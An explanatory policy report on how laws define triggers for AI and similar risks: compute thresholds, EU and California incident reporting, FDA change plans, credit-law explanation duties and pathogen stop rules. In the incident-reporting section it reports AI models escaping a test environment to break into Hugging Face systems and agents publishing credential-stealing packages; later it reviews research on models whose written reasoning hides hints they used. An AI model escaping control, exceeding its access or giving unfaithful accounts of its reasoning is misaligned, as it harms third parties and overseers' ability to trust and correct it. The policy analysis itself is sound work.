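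California legislators once tried to write the first aim into law. The version of an earlier bill, SB 1047, that the state senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also covered any model trained with enough compute that a developer could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a 10²⁶-operation model from 2024. Because the comparison was fixed to 2024, the bill would still have covered models that used better algorithms to reach the same performance with less compute. But developers would have had to forecast benchmark performance, and such forecasts are unreliable when existing models still score no better than chance.

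*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes how the final version of SB 1047 dropped this alternative and instead covered a model only if its training cost more than $100 million. Because computing gets cheaper, this condition would gradually have exempted models above the compute threshold as well. The governor vetoed the bill.

IT之家 reports that since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a lower threshold for large developers, 10²⁵ operations, the same figure as in the EU Act and the Sanders pause. McCandlish expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals because he thinks Anthropic trains models more efficiently. That makes the proposal more credible than a call for rules that burden only competitors. But if training efficiency improves sixfold a year, the new threshold would remain effective only 15 months longer than the old one.

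Training loss is another candidate for a fixed measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that laboratories agree on common limits based partly on loss and stop at each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Unlike compute, loss reflects better algorithms. But it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards for good results. A legal limit on loss would have treated three successive Claude Sonnet models alike. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that their losses were nearly identical, though they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own capability index.

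Kaplan worries that such a limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which carries its own risks. He would combine tests of finished models with measures of how well they can evade monitoring and how much of the development work AI does. These reflect the danger more directly than a count of operations, but they revive disputes over elicitation and scoring that the count avoids. A sensible law could use compute to decide which models to test and leave the harder measurements to the testers, which is roughly what the EU Act does.

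### Reporting serious incidents

Once the Act covers a model, its developer must report "serious incidents" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. This duty matters for unforeseen abilities because regulators cannot investigate a danger they don't know about. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* examines how the duty has worked and finds that its effect depends almost entirely on one definition.

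The drafters wrote that definition for AI systems with a specific purpose and did not adapt it when they added the rules on general-purpose models. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights;
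- serious harm to property or the environment.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Nobody was hurt, and Hugging Face does not count as critical infrastructure under EU law. The remaining ground for reporting was harm to property, which seems to mean physical objects. On the wording alone, OpenAI may have had no duty to report the incident.

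OpenAI did report it. Both the Commission's guidelines and a voluntary code of practice that OpenAI signed interpret "serious incidents" to include serious cybersecurity breaches. LawAI finds this reading convincing because the reporting duty exists to keep regulators informed of such dangers. But neither document binds a court or specifies how bad a breach must be to count as serious.

In another incident, in May, OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. But OpenAI filed no formal report on this one, a Commission spokesperson confirmed, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI has also not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI suggests that legal uncertainty may be part of the explanation. This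 is plausible but hard to prove, since a company that doesn't want to report has an incentive to interpret the law as unclear.

The Act's scope leaves another gap, because the Act applies to developers that place general-purpose models on the EU market (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face incident was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released that model on July 9, during the incident. LawAI thinks the Act probably covers the incident because Sol was involved. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI might have had no duty to report the same break-in.

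State officials said California's reporting duty did not cover the Hugging Face incident, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. McCandlish blamed the 10²⁶ compute threshold, but LawAI notes that public data does not confirm whether the internal model was above or below it. A lower threshold might not have helped, because three of SB 53's four categories of incident require physical harm or, in one case, at least $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk", which two honest developers could easily judge differently.

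LawAI would replace these judgements with observable events, such as a model getting around its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack by itself. Developers would have to report such an event even if it caused no harm. The duty would apply to all of a frontier developer's models, including internal ones below the compute threshold. Developers would also have to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that they could not avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them.

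The Commission can also request information when a company's report is missing or inadequate. In October it disclosed that the AI Office had sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic because the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which cites a Euronews report. Legal experts disagree about how far the Act applies in these cases. The requests concerned incidents that the companies had already made public. If the AI Office depends on such disclosures, it will not know what to ask about incidents that companies have not disclosed.

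## Change after release: medical devices and planned updates

Medical regulators have found a workable legal test for post-deployment drift, one of the three proposed triggers. An official checks whether the manufacturer declared the change before the device went on sale, not how far the device has drifted. The EU's AI Act contains a similar test.

### From locked algorithms to planned changes

According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. A manufacturer generally has to apply again before making a significant change. This suited early AI devices because their algorithms were mostly "locked", meaning they gave the same output for the same input and did not change with use. A learning algorithm keeps adjusting itself to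 new data, so its manufacturer might have to file a new application each week if every adjustment counted as significant.

In April 2019, the FDA proposed that manufacturers include a plan for future changes in their original application, so that the agency could authorise the changes together with the device. The law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) dates the first of these plans to 2020. Congress gave the plans an explicit legal basis in December 2022, when it added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A manufacturer can now make any change described in an authorised plan without a new application.

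The FDA explained how to write a predetermined change control plan in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), and issued the current version of that guidance in August 2025. A plan lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make and assesses their benefits and risks. It also sets out how the manufacturer will collect data and retrain and test the software, and what results the new version must achieve.

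One hypothetical example in the guidance is software that monitors intensive care patients and sounds an alarm when their condition becomes unstable. The plan lets the manufacturer retrain the software to reduce false alarms, as long as it detects real instability about as well as before. Suppose the original version detects 90% of real cases and the plan requires the retrained version to detect at least 88%. Once the manufacturer has run the agreed test, two officials who compare the result with that limit should reach the same answer.

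In another version of the example, the retrained software turns out to predict instability before it begins, which nobody had planned, and the manufacturer wants to advertise the new ability. The FDA would require a new application, because the plan neither lists the ability nor explains how to test it. An official can determine this by reading the plan, without searching the company's emails for forecasts to establish whether the engineers could have predicted the ability.

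If a manufacturer departs from its plan, US law generally treats the device as "adulterated" and "misbranded", which makes it illegal to sell and lets the FDA seek its seizure. But the ban covers only the changed version, and the manufacturer can end it by getting that version authorised, so it is tolerable for the rule to catch some harmless changes. In a third example, a manufacturer retrains ventilator software as planned but has to use a different reference standard to judge the results. The manufacturer needs a new application even if the new version is better for patients.

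The law is less precise about changes that no plan covers. The manufacturer must decide whether such a change "could significantly affect" the device's safety or effectiveness, and the FDA may disagree. A plan is therefore a rule-like exemption from this standard, useful mainly because it lets the manufacturer avoid arguing about what is significant.

Few manufacturers use the exemption. Patryk Dabek and colleagues found plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4% (Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). They could not identify why the other devices had none. One possible reason is that a plan, like Kaplow's rules, takes more work at the start and is worthwhile only with repeated use, so a company that rarely updates a locked algorithm has little to gain.

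The plans are useful for locked algorithms that do get updates. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes a new version of Fibresolve, a program that helps doctors diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. Under its plan, the new version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) and specificity (the share of patients without the disease it clears). The developers ran the final test on patients who were not in the training data.

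### Substantial modification in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, including many AI medical devices, to undergo a "conformity assessment" before they go on sale and another after any "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. Article 43(4) exempts changes to a system that keeps learning after release if the manufacturer determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

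"Foreseen" has a narrower meaning here than in a ban on unforeseen abilities. Suppose an engineer correctly predicts in an email that retraining will make X-ray software better at finding broken ribs, but the company leaves the prediction out of the assessment. Under the Act, the company did not foresee the change, because officials only need to look at the assessment file and the email is irrelevant.

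Khan and Saeed (2026) point out in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* that the Act does not specify how detailed the description of planned changes must be. A manufacturer could try to evade the rule by declaring "retraining to improve accuracy" and then calling every later change planned. The FDA addresses this problem by reviewing the plan itself. It recommends a limited number of specific changes, each linked to a test, and it can refuse to authorise a vague plan.

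If the manufacturer declared nothing, officials still have to judge whether a change affects compliance. Khan and Saeed would treat retraining as a substantial modification if it alters clinically relevant performance figures in the documentation. This test would be fairly easy to apply, but taken literally it would require a new assessment for software whose accuracy rose from 91% to 92%.

Amendments in July 2026 postponed the EU's high-risk duties for medical devices to August 2, 2028, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. Other countries may adopt change control plans before then, since an international forum of device regulators has finalised principles for them (RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*).

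### New scanners, same software

The declared-change test works poorly for a hospital that replaces its scanners but doesn't change its X-ray software. Khan and Saeed note that imaging software typically loses accuracy on equipment unlike the equipment it was trained for. Suppose the hospital treats 500 patients with confirmed pneumonia every six months, and the software misses 20 of them (4%) with the old scanners and 45 (9%) with the new ones.

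| What happens | US device law | EU AI Act, once it applies |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital changes its scanners and the manufacturer does nothing | No new application | No new assessment |
| The manufacturer adds the new scanners to its supported equipment, as it had planned | No new application if the software passes the planned tests | No new assessment |
| The manufacturer retrains the software on the new images, which it had not planned | New application if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | New assessment if the change affects compliance or purpose |

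Patients are in the most danger in the first row, but neither law's test for changes applies there because nobody has changed the device. Both tests may apply in the last row, where the manufacturer is trying to fix the problem.

Other duties could reveal the decline. Lenz (2026) explains in *Regulating a Moving Target* that US quality rules require manufacturers to verify a released device again when they change its design, although its performance can drift without a design change. Manufacturers must also report adverse events, but a missed pneumonia may look like an ordinary misreading unless someone re-examines the image. Congress has ordered the FDA to report on whether it needs new powers to monitor AI devices in use, according to the Congressional Research Service.

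The EU Act is more likely to catch the problem, because Article 72 will require manufacturers to monitor how their systems perform in use. Even then, pooled results could hide the decline. If 49 other hospitals of the same size still have a miss rate of 4%, the average across all 50 rises only to 4.1%.

A regulator could address drift more directly by limiting the miss rate. For example, it could require a hospital to suspend the software if it misses more than 7% of 500 confirmed cases. Staff could apply this limit without knowing why the software got worse. They would need a sample of roughly that size, because 4 misses in 100 cases before the change and 9 in 100 after it could easily differ by chance.

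### Drift that comes from the test

A limit on the miss rate can also give a false alarm if the mix of patients changes. Suppose the software misses 2% of severe pneumonias and 12% of mild ones, and mild cases rise from 20% to 70% of the total. The overall miss rate goes from 4% to 9%, although the scanners and the software are the same:

before: 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 12% = 4%

after: 0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 12% = 9%

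The choice of test cases caused a well-known dispute about OpenAI's GPT-4. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the model's March and June 2023 versions, including by asking both whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%. Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 had become much worse.

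Kapoor and Narayanan replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. A model that could not identify primes would therefore score 100% if it always answered "prime" and 0% if it always answered "not prime". Kapoor and Narayanan also tested numbers that were not prime and concluded that the two versions differed mostly in their default answer.

When Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added 500 non-prime numbers to the test, accuracy still fell from 84% to 51%, partly because the June version was less likely to follow the instruction to reason step by step. The drift was real but much smaller than it had first appeared. A test with only non-prime numbers would have shown an improvement, so a ban triggered by falling accuracy could have depended on which numbers the tester picked.

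The same study found that the share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version had started putting formatting marks around its code. As with exact-match scoring, all-or-nothing grading turned a small change in output into a large drop in the score. Kapoor and Narayanan accepted that the model's behaviour had changed, which could break a product that ran the code automatically. But the change in formatting did not mean that the model had lost the ability to write programs.

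Some developers use a language model to judge a clinical AI system's answers, and updating that judge can change the system's scores even when the system itself has stayed the same. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the FDA's guidance on change control plans sets no validation thresholds for such judges. The paper proposes an independent clinical evaluation whenever a manufacturer relies on an AI judge to choose an update.

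### Models whose uses nobody can list

A change control plan depends on the device having an intended use. The planned changes must stay within that use, and the manufacturer has to link each one to a test. Developers of a general-purpose model cannot list everything people will do with it, so they cannot test an update against every use.

The FDA avoids this problem by evaluating the finished medical product instead of the general-purpose model inside it. It took this approach in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, an August 2026 discussion paper that does not change policy. The consultancy Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives the example of UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. UpDoc uses a language model to converse with the user, but a fixed protocol operates underneath. In June 2026, the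 Congressional Research Service still thought the FDA had authorised no generative AI device, so it may not have counted UpDoc as one.

A manufacturer that restricts a model in this way defines the product's use but may still not control the model. If the supplier retrains it, the product can behave differently even though the manufacturer changed nothing. The FDA has asked how manufacturers should detect such updates, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Khan and Saeed consider a similar case under EU law, in which a supplier's update alters how a tool ranks patients by urgency. They would treat the update as a substantial modification and return to the last validated version until a new assessment is complete. That is possible only if the supplier keeps the old version available, so a manufacturer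 should require this in its contract.

The FDA also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Repeating the original tests could reveal a supplier's unannounced update, but not the hospital's scanner problem, because the test images would still come from the old scanners. To find that problem, clinicians would have to review a sample of real cases, which the FDA also suggested. Lenz doubts that the agency will accept more uncertainty before release, since its device centre has been reluctant to do so in the past.

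For a general-purpose model, a regulator could replace the list of uses with a list of abilities. A developer might declare that its next update will improve the model's programming but keep its score on a named hacking test below 30%. If the model scored higher, the developer would need a review before releasing the update. The EU's systemic-risk rules already require developers to evaluate their models, so this would mainly add a limit set in advance. A reviewer could reject a limit that was too high, but the tests would still cover only the listed abilities.

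Software that changes itself is harder to fit into a plan. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) treats the change control plan as the main US mechanism for agents that keep evolving after release. The FDA will consider plans for automatic updates and suggests that manufacturers set boundaries for them. But it also wants a list of specific changes, and if an agent chooses its own changes, its manufacturer can declare little beyond those boundaries.

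The declared-change test also relies on manufacturers having a reason to disclose new abilities. In the FDA's example, the patient monitor needed a new review because its manufacturer wanted to advertise that it could predict instability, but no company would advertise that its customer-service model can attack routers. The company would still have followed its plan if it had declared the update as an improvement in programming and no listed test covered routers.

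## Inscrutable models and the duty to give reasons in credit law

US credit law deals with inscrutable models by making lenders produce a document that others can check, much as an FDA official can read a change control plan without measuring how far a device has drifted. A lender that refuses an application must give specific reasons, and it breaks the law if it can't do so because its model is too opaque.

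The duty to give reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a law against discrimination in lending. Congress strengthened it in 1976, long before lenders used machine learning, so the duty does not depend on any definition of AI or opacity. Congress expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain their decisions. Applicants who knew the reasons could also improve their finances or point out a mistake.

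### How a missing reason rules out a model

Suppose a bank uses a neural network to decide on car loans and turns an applicant down. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, this is an "adverse action". The bank must notify her within 30 days of receiving her completed application, and it must either state its specific reasons or explain how she can get them. It can't just tell her that she failed to reach the qualifying score.

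The official interpretation of the regulation, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The bank may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. If the bank cannot work out which factors drove the network's decision, it cannot write a lawful notice, and every refusal based on the network is a violation.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer finance, stated in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that lenders may not use complex algorithms that prevent them from giving specific and accurate reasons. It added that a lender's failure to understand its own methods is no defence.

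A year later, CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) addressed lenders that tick the closest reason on a standard form. If an algorithm refuses someone because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably be an inadequate explanation, even if the lender believes that the profession predicts income. "Purchasing history" would probably also be inadequate for a customer whose credit limit the lender cut because of the kind of shop she used.

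The law restricts what the bank does with the network but leaves the network itself legal. The bank could still use it to forecast how many staff its branches need. It could also use it to approve loans, since the law doesn't require reasons for approvals. A bank might therefore let the network approve some applicants and send the rest to a simple scorecard, which would supply the reasons for any refusal. Under the official interpretation, if a scoring system neither approves nor refuses an application and an employee then refuses it, the reasons must come from both stages. By analogy, the bank would have to explain why the network had not approved the loan.

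### What survived the withdrawal of the circulars

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the bureau explained that it was cutting back its own enforcement and would now issue guidance only when doing so was necessary and reduced the burden on businesses. It objected that many of the documents went beyond the statutes, but it did not single out these two. It also left open whether it might reissue some of the documents. The CFPB's *Recent updates*, a list of its publications, showed no replacement in early December 2026.

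The withdrawal did not change lenders' duty to give applicants reasons, because that duty comes from the Act and Regulation B, which are binding law. The circulars were policy statements that bound nobody outside the bureau. The CFPB amended Regulation B in 2026, but the changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concern discrimination claims, the discouragement of applicants and special lending programmes, not the duty to give reasons. A court could still reach the 2022 conclusion from the text alone, because a lender that cannot identify its reasons cannot state them accurately.

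A footnote in the 2022 circular warned that explanations computed after a decision only approximate the model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation. The official interpretation requires accuracy but does not mention validation, so lenders can now argue more easily that running a standard explanation tool is enough.

Enforcement has also weakened, although state attorneys general and other federal regulators can still act and applicants can sue lenders for damages, as Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) points out. The consumer-law centre NCLC (2025) advises lawyers on using the withdrawn documents in such suits. But an applicant who receives a false reason cannot easily tell, so private suits are a poor substitute for inspectors with access to the model. In November 2026 the advocacy group Better Markets complained that new AI guidance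 from the regulator of national banks did not address refusals without a clear reason, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026).

### Checking a notice instead of a model

Credit law requires only that a notice name the factors behind a particular refusal, so it does not have to settle how explainable a model must be. Before launching a model, a bank can check whether it can meet this requirement by trying to write notices for last year's applications. The main piece of evidence is the notice itself, which the refused applicant already has.

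The duty to give reasons also applies often enough for its details to become settled, unlike a rarely used AI ban. Regulators have even explained that a lender that considers only bank references must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

The law is easier to satisfy because it asks for so little. A bank need not explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so "length of residence" is acceptable even if the applicant cannot tell whether she has lived at her address for too short a time. It also lets lenders choose between methods of selecting reasons. One compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, and another compares them with the average for all applicants. These invented figures come from a scorecard with a pass mark of 180:

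| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 | 48 | 75 |
| Existing debt | 35 | 50 | 50 |
| Length of residence | 15 | 40 | 35 |
| Income | 50 | 44 | 55 |
| Total | 140 | 182 | 215 |

Compared with applicants who just passed, the applicant falls furthest behind on length of residence (25 points) and debt (15 points). Compared with all applicants, she falls furthest behind on payment history (35 points) and length of residence (20 points). A bank that discloses two reasons could lawfully send her either pair, although the first would lead her to pay off debt and the second to pay her bills on time.

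Even so, an inspector could check either notice with a calculator, because the scorecard adds up these points. A neural network combines its inputs in ways that may not separate into points. Suppose it refuses only applicants who have both high debt and a new job. A refused applicant would have got her loan if either had been different, so there is no fact about which was the larger reason.

### Explanation tools that contradict each other

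Lenders with complex models can use software that estimates how much each input mattered. One popular tool, LIME, makes small changes to an application, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. Another, SHAP, divides the output among the inputs according to how much each adds when combined with different sets of the others. Both can produce a ranked list of reasons for practically any model, so a lender that uses either one can fill in the notice.

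The lists often differ. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies, and 21 of them had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One described a loan refusal in which the first method counted a bankruptcy towards the refusal and the second counted it against. The researchers then compared six methods on four real datasets and found frequent disagreement across several types of model. One of their measures is the share of top factors that two explanations have in common:

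feature agreement = (factors in both top-k lists) / k

The two pairs of reasons from the scorecard share one of their two factors, so their agreement is 0.5. A stricter measure counts a shared factor only if it has the same rank in both pairs. By that measure their agreement is 0, because length of residence ranks first in one pair and second in the other.

Krishna and colleagues also showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to decide. The samples were small, and the study is nearly five years old. But whenever two respectable methods disagree, a lender can choose the more convenient answer. If SHAP lists the applicant's neighbourhood first and LIME lists her debt, the lender has an obvious reason to prefer LIME.

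Making the tools agree would not solve this, because two methods can agree and both be wrong. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposed training models so that different methods give more similar explanations, and treated the amount of disagreement as something developers can adjust. Such training would make notices more consistent, but an inspector could not take the agreement as proof of accuracy, because it would reflect how the lender had trained the model.

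A lender is safest using a model, such as a scorecard or a small decision tree, whose arithmetic directly shows the reasons for each decision. But complex models are often more accurate. If a neural network would correctly approve 50 people whom the scorecard turns down, the duty to give reasons keeps those 50 from getting loans. Congress accepted this kind of tradeoff when it gave applicants a right to an explanation, though it could not have known how many people would lose out.

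### Reasons written by a language model

A language model makes it even easier to produce a reason. If a bank gave one an application and asked for a decision with an explanation, the model would write a specific, fluent paragraph every time. The barrier described in the 2022 circular would seem to disappear, because the bank would always have a reason to give.

Researchers plant a hint to test whether such explanations reflect what drove the answer. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with an added line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C". If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint.

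Chua and Evans found in 2025 that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, which writes out a long chain of thought before answering, acknowledged a hint of this kind 59% of the time, compared with 7% for an ordinary DeepSeek model. Also in 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. On average, R1 mentioned the hints it had used 39% of the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time. If a bank's model behaved like Claude 3.7 Sonnet and applicants' postcodes made the difference in 1,000 refusals, about 750 of the explanations would not mention the postcode.

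That calculation applies results from exam questions to loans, and both models are now old. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews evidence that faithfulness, the match between stated and actual reasoning, depends on the task as well as the model. How well observers can monitor a model's reasoning also varies sharply between model families. A bank would therefore have to test its own model on its own loan decisions rather than rely on a general faithfulness score. *Lie to Me* also cites a finding that a model's internal reasoning may be more faithful than the answer it shows the user. If so, a bank that copied the visible answer into its notices would send applicants the less faithful account.

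*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that the hint test is unfair because reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and tested this on three small and medium-sized models. Any summary leaves something out, and what it includes may still have contributed to the answer. This is a good objection to calling such models deceptive, but it would not help a bank, because Regulation B forbids leaving out a principal reason even if the reasons given are accurate.

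A regulator could avoid the argument about faithfulness by testing the stated reasons directly. For example, it could take 1,000 refusals, replace the facts named in each notice with values typical of successful applicants, and run the applications again. If 900 refusals became approvals, the stated reasons would have mattered, but if only 300 did, something else was probably blocking most of the applicants. The regulator would also have to change the same number of unnamed facts for comparison, because a bank could otherwise pass by naming the four most influential factors in every notice. Two officials with access to the model could run this test and get nearly the same result without understanding the model.

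### What European law requires a company to explain

The EU gives people a right to more than a list of factors. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her credit too poor. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) in February 2025.

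SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) reports that the company must explain the method it actually used, including which of the customer's data it used and how. Providing the algorithm or describing every step of the calculation is not enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell customers to what extent different data would have changed the result. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

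The word "how" sets a stricter requirement than US law, which lets a lender name a factor without explaining its effect. A Colorado law that takes effect on January 1, 2027 falls between the two. Banks will have to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data the AI used to refuse them, and let them correct errors, according to Crosman (2026), *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*. An inspector could easily check whether a bank has shown all the data, but a customer who receives 200 entries still won't know which ones mattered.

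A company that scores customers with a general-purpose language model would not satisfy the European Court by publishing the weights, and any explanation the model generated for its score might be false. The Court's suggestion of showing how different data would have changed the result is more practical. The company could rerun CK's application with a higher income and report, for example, that another €200 a month would have got her the contract. It can do this even if nobody understands the model, but it must still choose which of many possible changes to report, and different companies may choose differently.

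Such an answer might help CK get a contract next time without showing whether the refusal was justified. According to SmarterArticles, three German researchers concluded that the most popular explanation methods cannot, for mathematical reasons, show whether a decision was wrong. If a model unfairly penalises everyone in a certain district, a perfectly accurate explanation would show the penalty but not that it was unfair.

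### Scores that nobody could check

A school district in Houston used software from the company SAS to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, and teachers could lose their jobs over low scores. Teachers challenged the scores because they could not check them. SAS kept its method secret, and the district did not verify the scores. An error in one teacher's data could also change other teachers' scores, so the district would not correct a single score without redoing the whole analysis.

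The US Constitution forbids public bodies from taking away property, which can include a secure job, without a fair procedure. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge let the teachers take a claim under this rule to trial because they had no meaningful way to verify their scores. He rejected their separate claim that the scoring system was irrational, since the Constitution allows governments to use blunt tools. The parties settled before trial, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers because of scores that remained unverified. The case is therefore only a modest precedent, and due process does not bind private lenders.

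If a school district rated lessons with a general-purpose model, a similar ruling would require it to keep the teacher's data, the exact instructions and the version of the model it used. The district would also need a supplier that kept the old version running, and settings that made the model give the same output each time. An independent expert could then repeat the calculation and catch a mistyped score or a missing class. But even after confirming the rating, the expert might be unable to tell the teacher what she had done badly.

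## A stop rule for unexpected results: US oversight of pathogen research

US agencies that fund virus research have already had to write rules for abilities nobody predicted, because a virus altered in a laboratory can turn out more dangerous than its makers expected. Scientists alter viruses to learn how new diseases arise and how to treat them. Work that makes a pathogen more harmful or more contagious is called gain-of-function research, and critics fear that an enhanced virus could escape and start a pandemic.

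The agencies have used two kinds of trigger, one based on a forecast made before the work begins and the other on a measurement taken during it. Both applied to a grant held by EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit that studied diseases passing from animals to people. Official records of the dispute that followed show in unusual detail how such triggers work in practice.

### A forecast and a number

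In October 2014 the White House paused federal funding for projects that "may be reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible between them by the respiratory route. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) replaced the pause in December 2017 with a framework that used the same standard. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency for medical research, had to refer a project to an HHS panel if the project could be reasonably anticipated to create, transfer or use an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen". The panel weighed the risks and benefits before NIH decided whether to fund the project.

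This standard gives researchers more notice than a ban on unforeseen abilities, because they can ask for a ruling before they start. But it doesn't specify how likely the enhancement has to be. Suppose two reviewers agree that a project has a 5% chance of producing a more dangerous virus. One may think 5% is too low for the outcome to be reasonably anticipated, while the other may think it is enough because the outcome could be a pandemic.

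A forecast also can't account for unexpected results, so NIH added a numerical limit to EcoHealth's grant. The grant, awarded in 2014, paid for research on bat coronaviruses, some of it at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. According to HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum* (2025), the NIH institute in charge warned EcoHealth in May 2016 that the work might fall under the pause and gave EcoHealth 15 days to say whether it did. EcoHealth replied that the new viruses were highly unlikely to be dangerous, and offered to stop and report if their growth passed certain benchmarks.

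The institute accepted the forecast and made the offer a condition of the grant. If a new virus showed growth more than "1 log" above its parent strain, EcoHealth had to stop all experiments with that virus and hand over the data on these "unanticipated outcomes". One log is a factor of ten, so the condition was:

log₁₀(growth of the new virus / growth of its parent strain) > 1

This is a sensible way to handle surprise because nobody has to prove what the researchers foresaw, and a false alarm only pauses the research while officials look at the data. But the wording of the condition varied between award notices.

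| Award notice | Comparison | What EcoHealth had to do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Parent strain | Stop the experiments and provide the data | None stated |
| 2017 | NIH left the condition out by mistake | | |
| 2018 | "Wild type strains" | Notify NIH, which might require a further review | "Immediately" |

The limit stayed at tenfold, but the 2018 notice no longer ordered EcoHealth to stop. The baseline may also have changed from the parent strain to a strain found in nature. If so, a virus that grew 20 times as well as a weak parent strain but only 7 times as well as the natural one would exceed the 2016 limit but not the 2018 one.

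### Did the result exceed the limit?

EcoHealth's report on the fifth year of the grant was due in September 2019, but NIH did not receive it until August 2021. NIH concluded that one experiment in the report had probably exceeded the limit and that EcoHealth should have reported it immediately. NIH later told auditors that it did not believe the experiment was connected to the virus that causes COVID-19.

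EcoHealth disputed the measurement in a reply included in the HHS inspector general's audit, *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023). It argued that virologists normally use "growth" to mean the concentration of infectious virus, or titer. The experiment had instead counted copies of the virus's genetic material, which also come from dead and incomplete viruses. EcoHealth added that the new viruses' early lead had disappeared by the end of the experiment and that nobody had repeated the work.

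These invented figures show how much depends on the choice of measurement:

| Measurement | Parent strain | New virus | Ratio | Over the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic copies, early | 2 million | 60 million | 30 | Yes |
| Genetic copies, at the end | 500 million | 600 million | 1.2 | No |
| Infectious virus | Not measured | Not measured | Unknown | Unknown |

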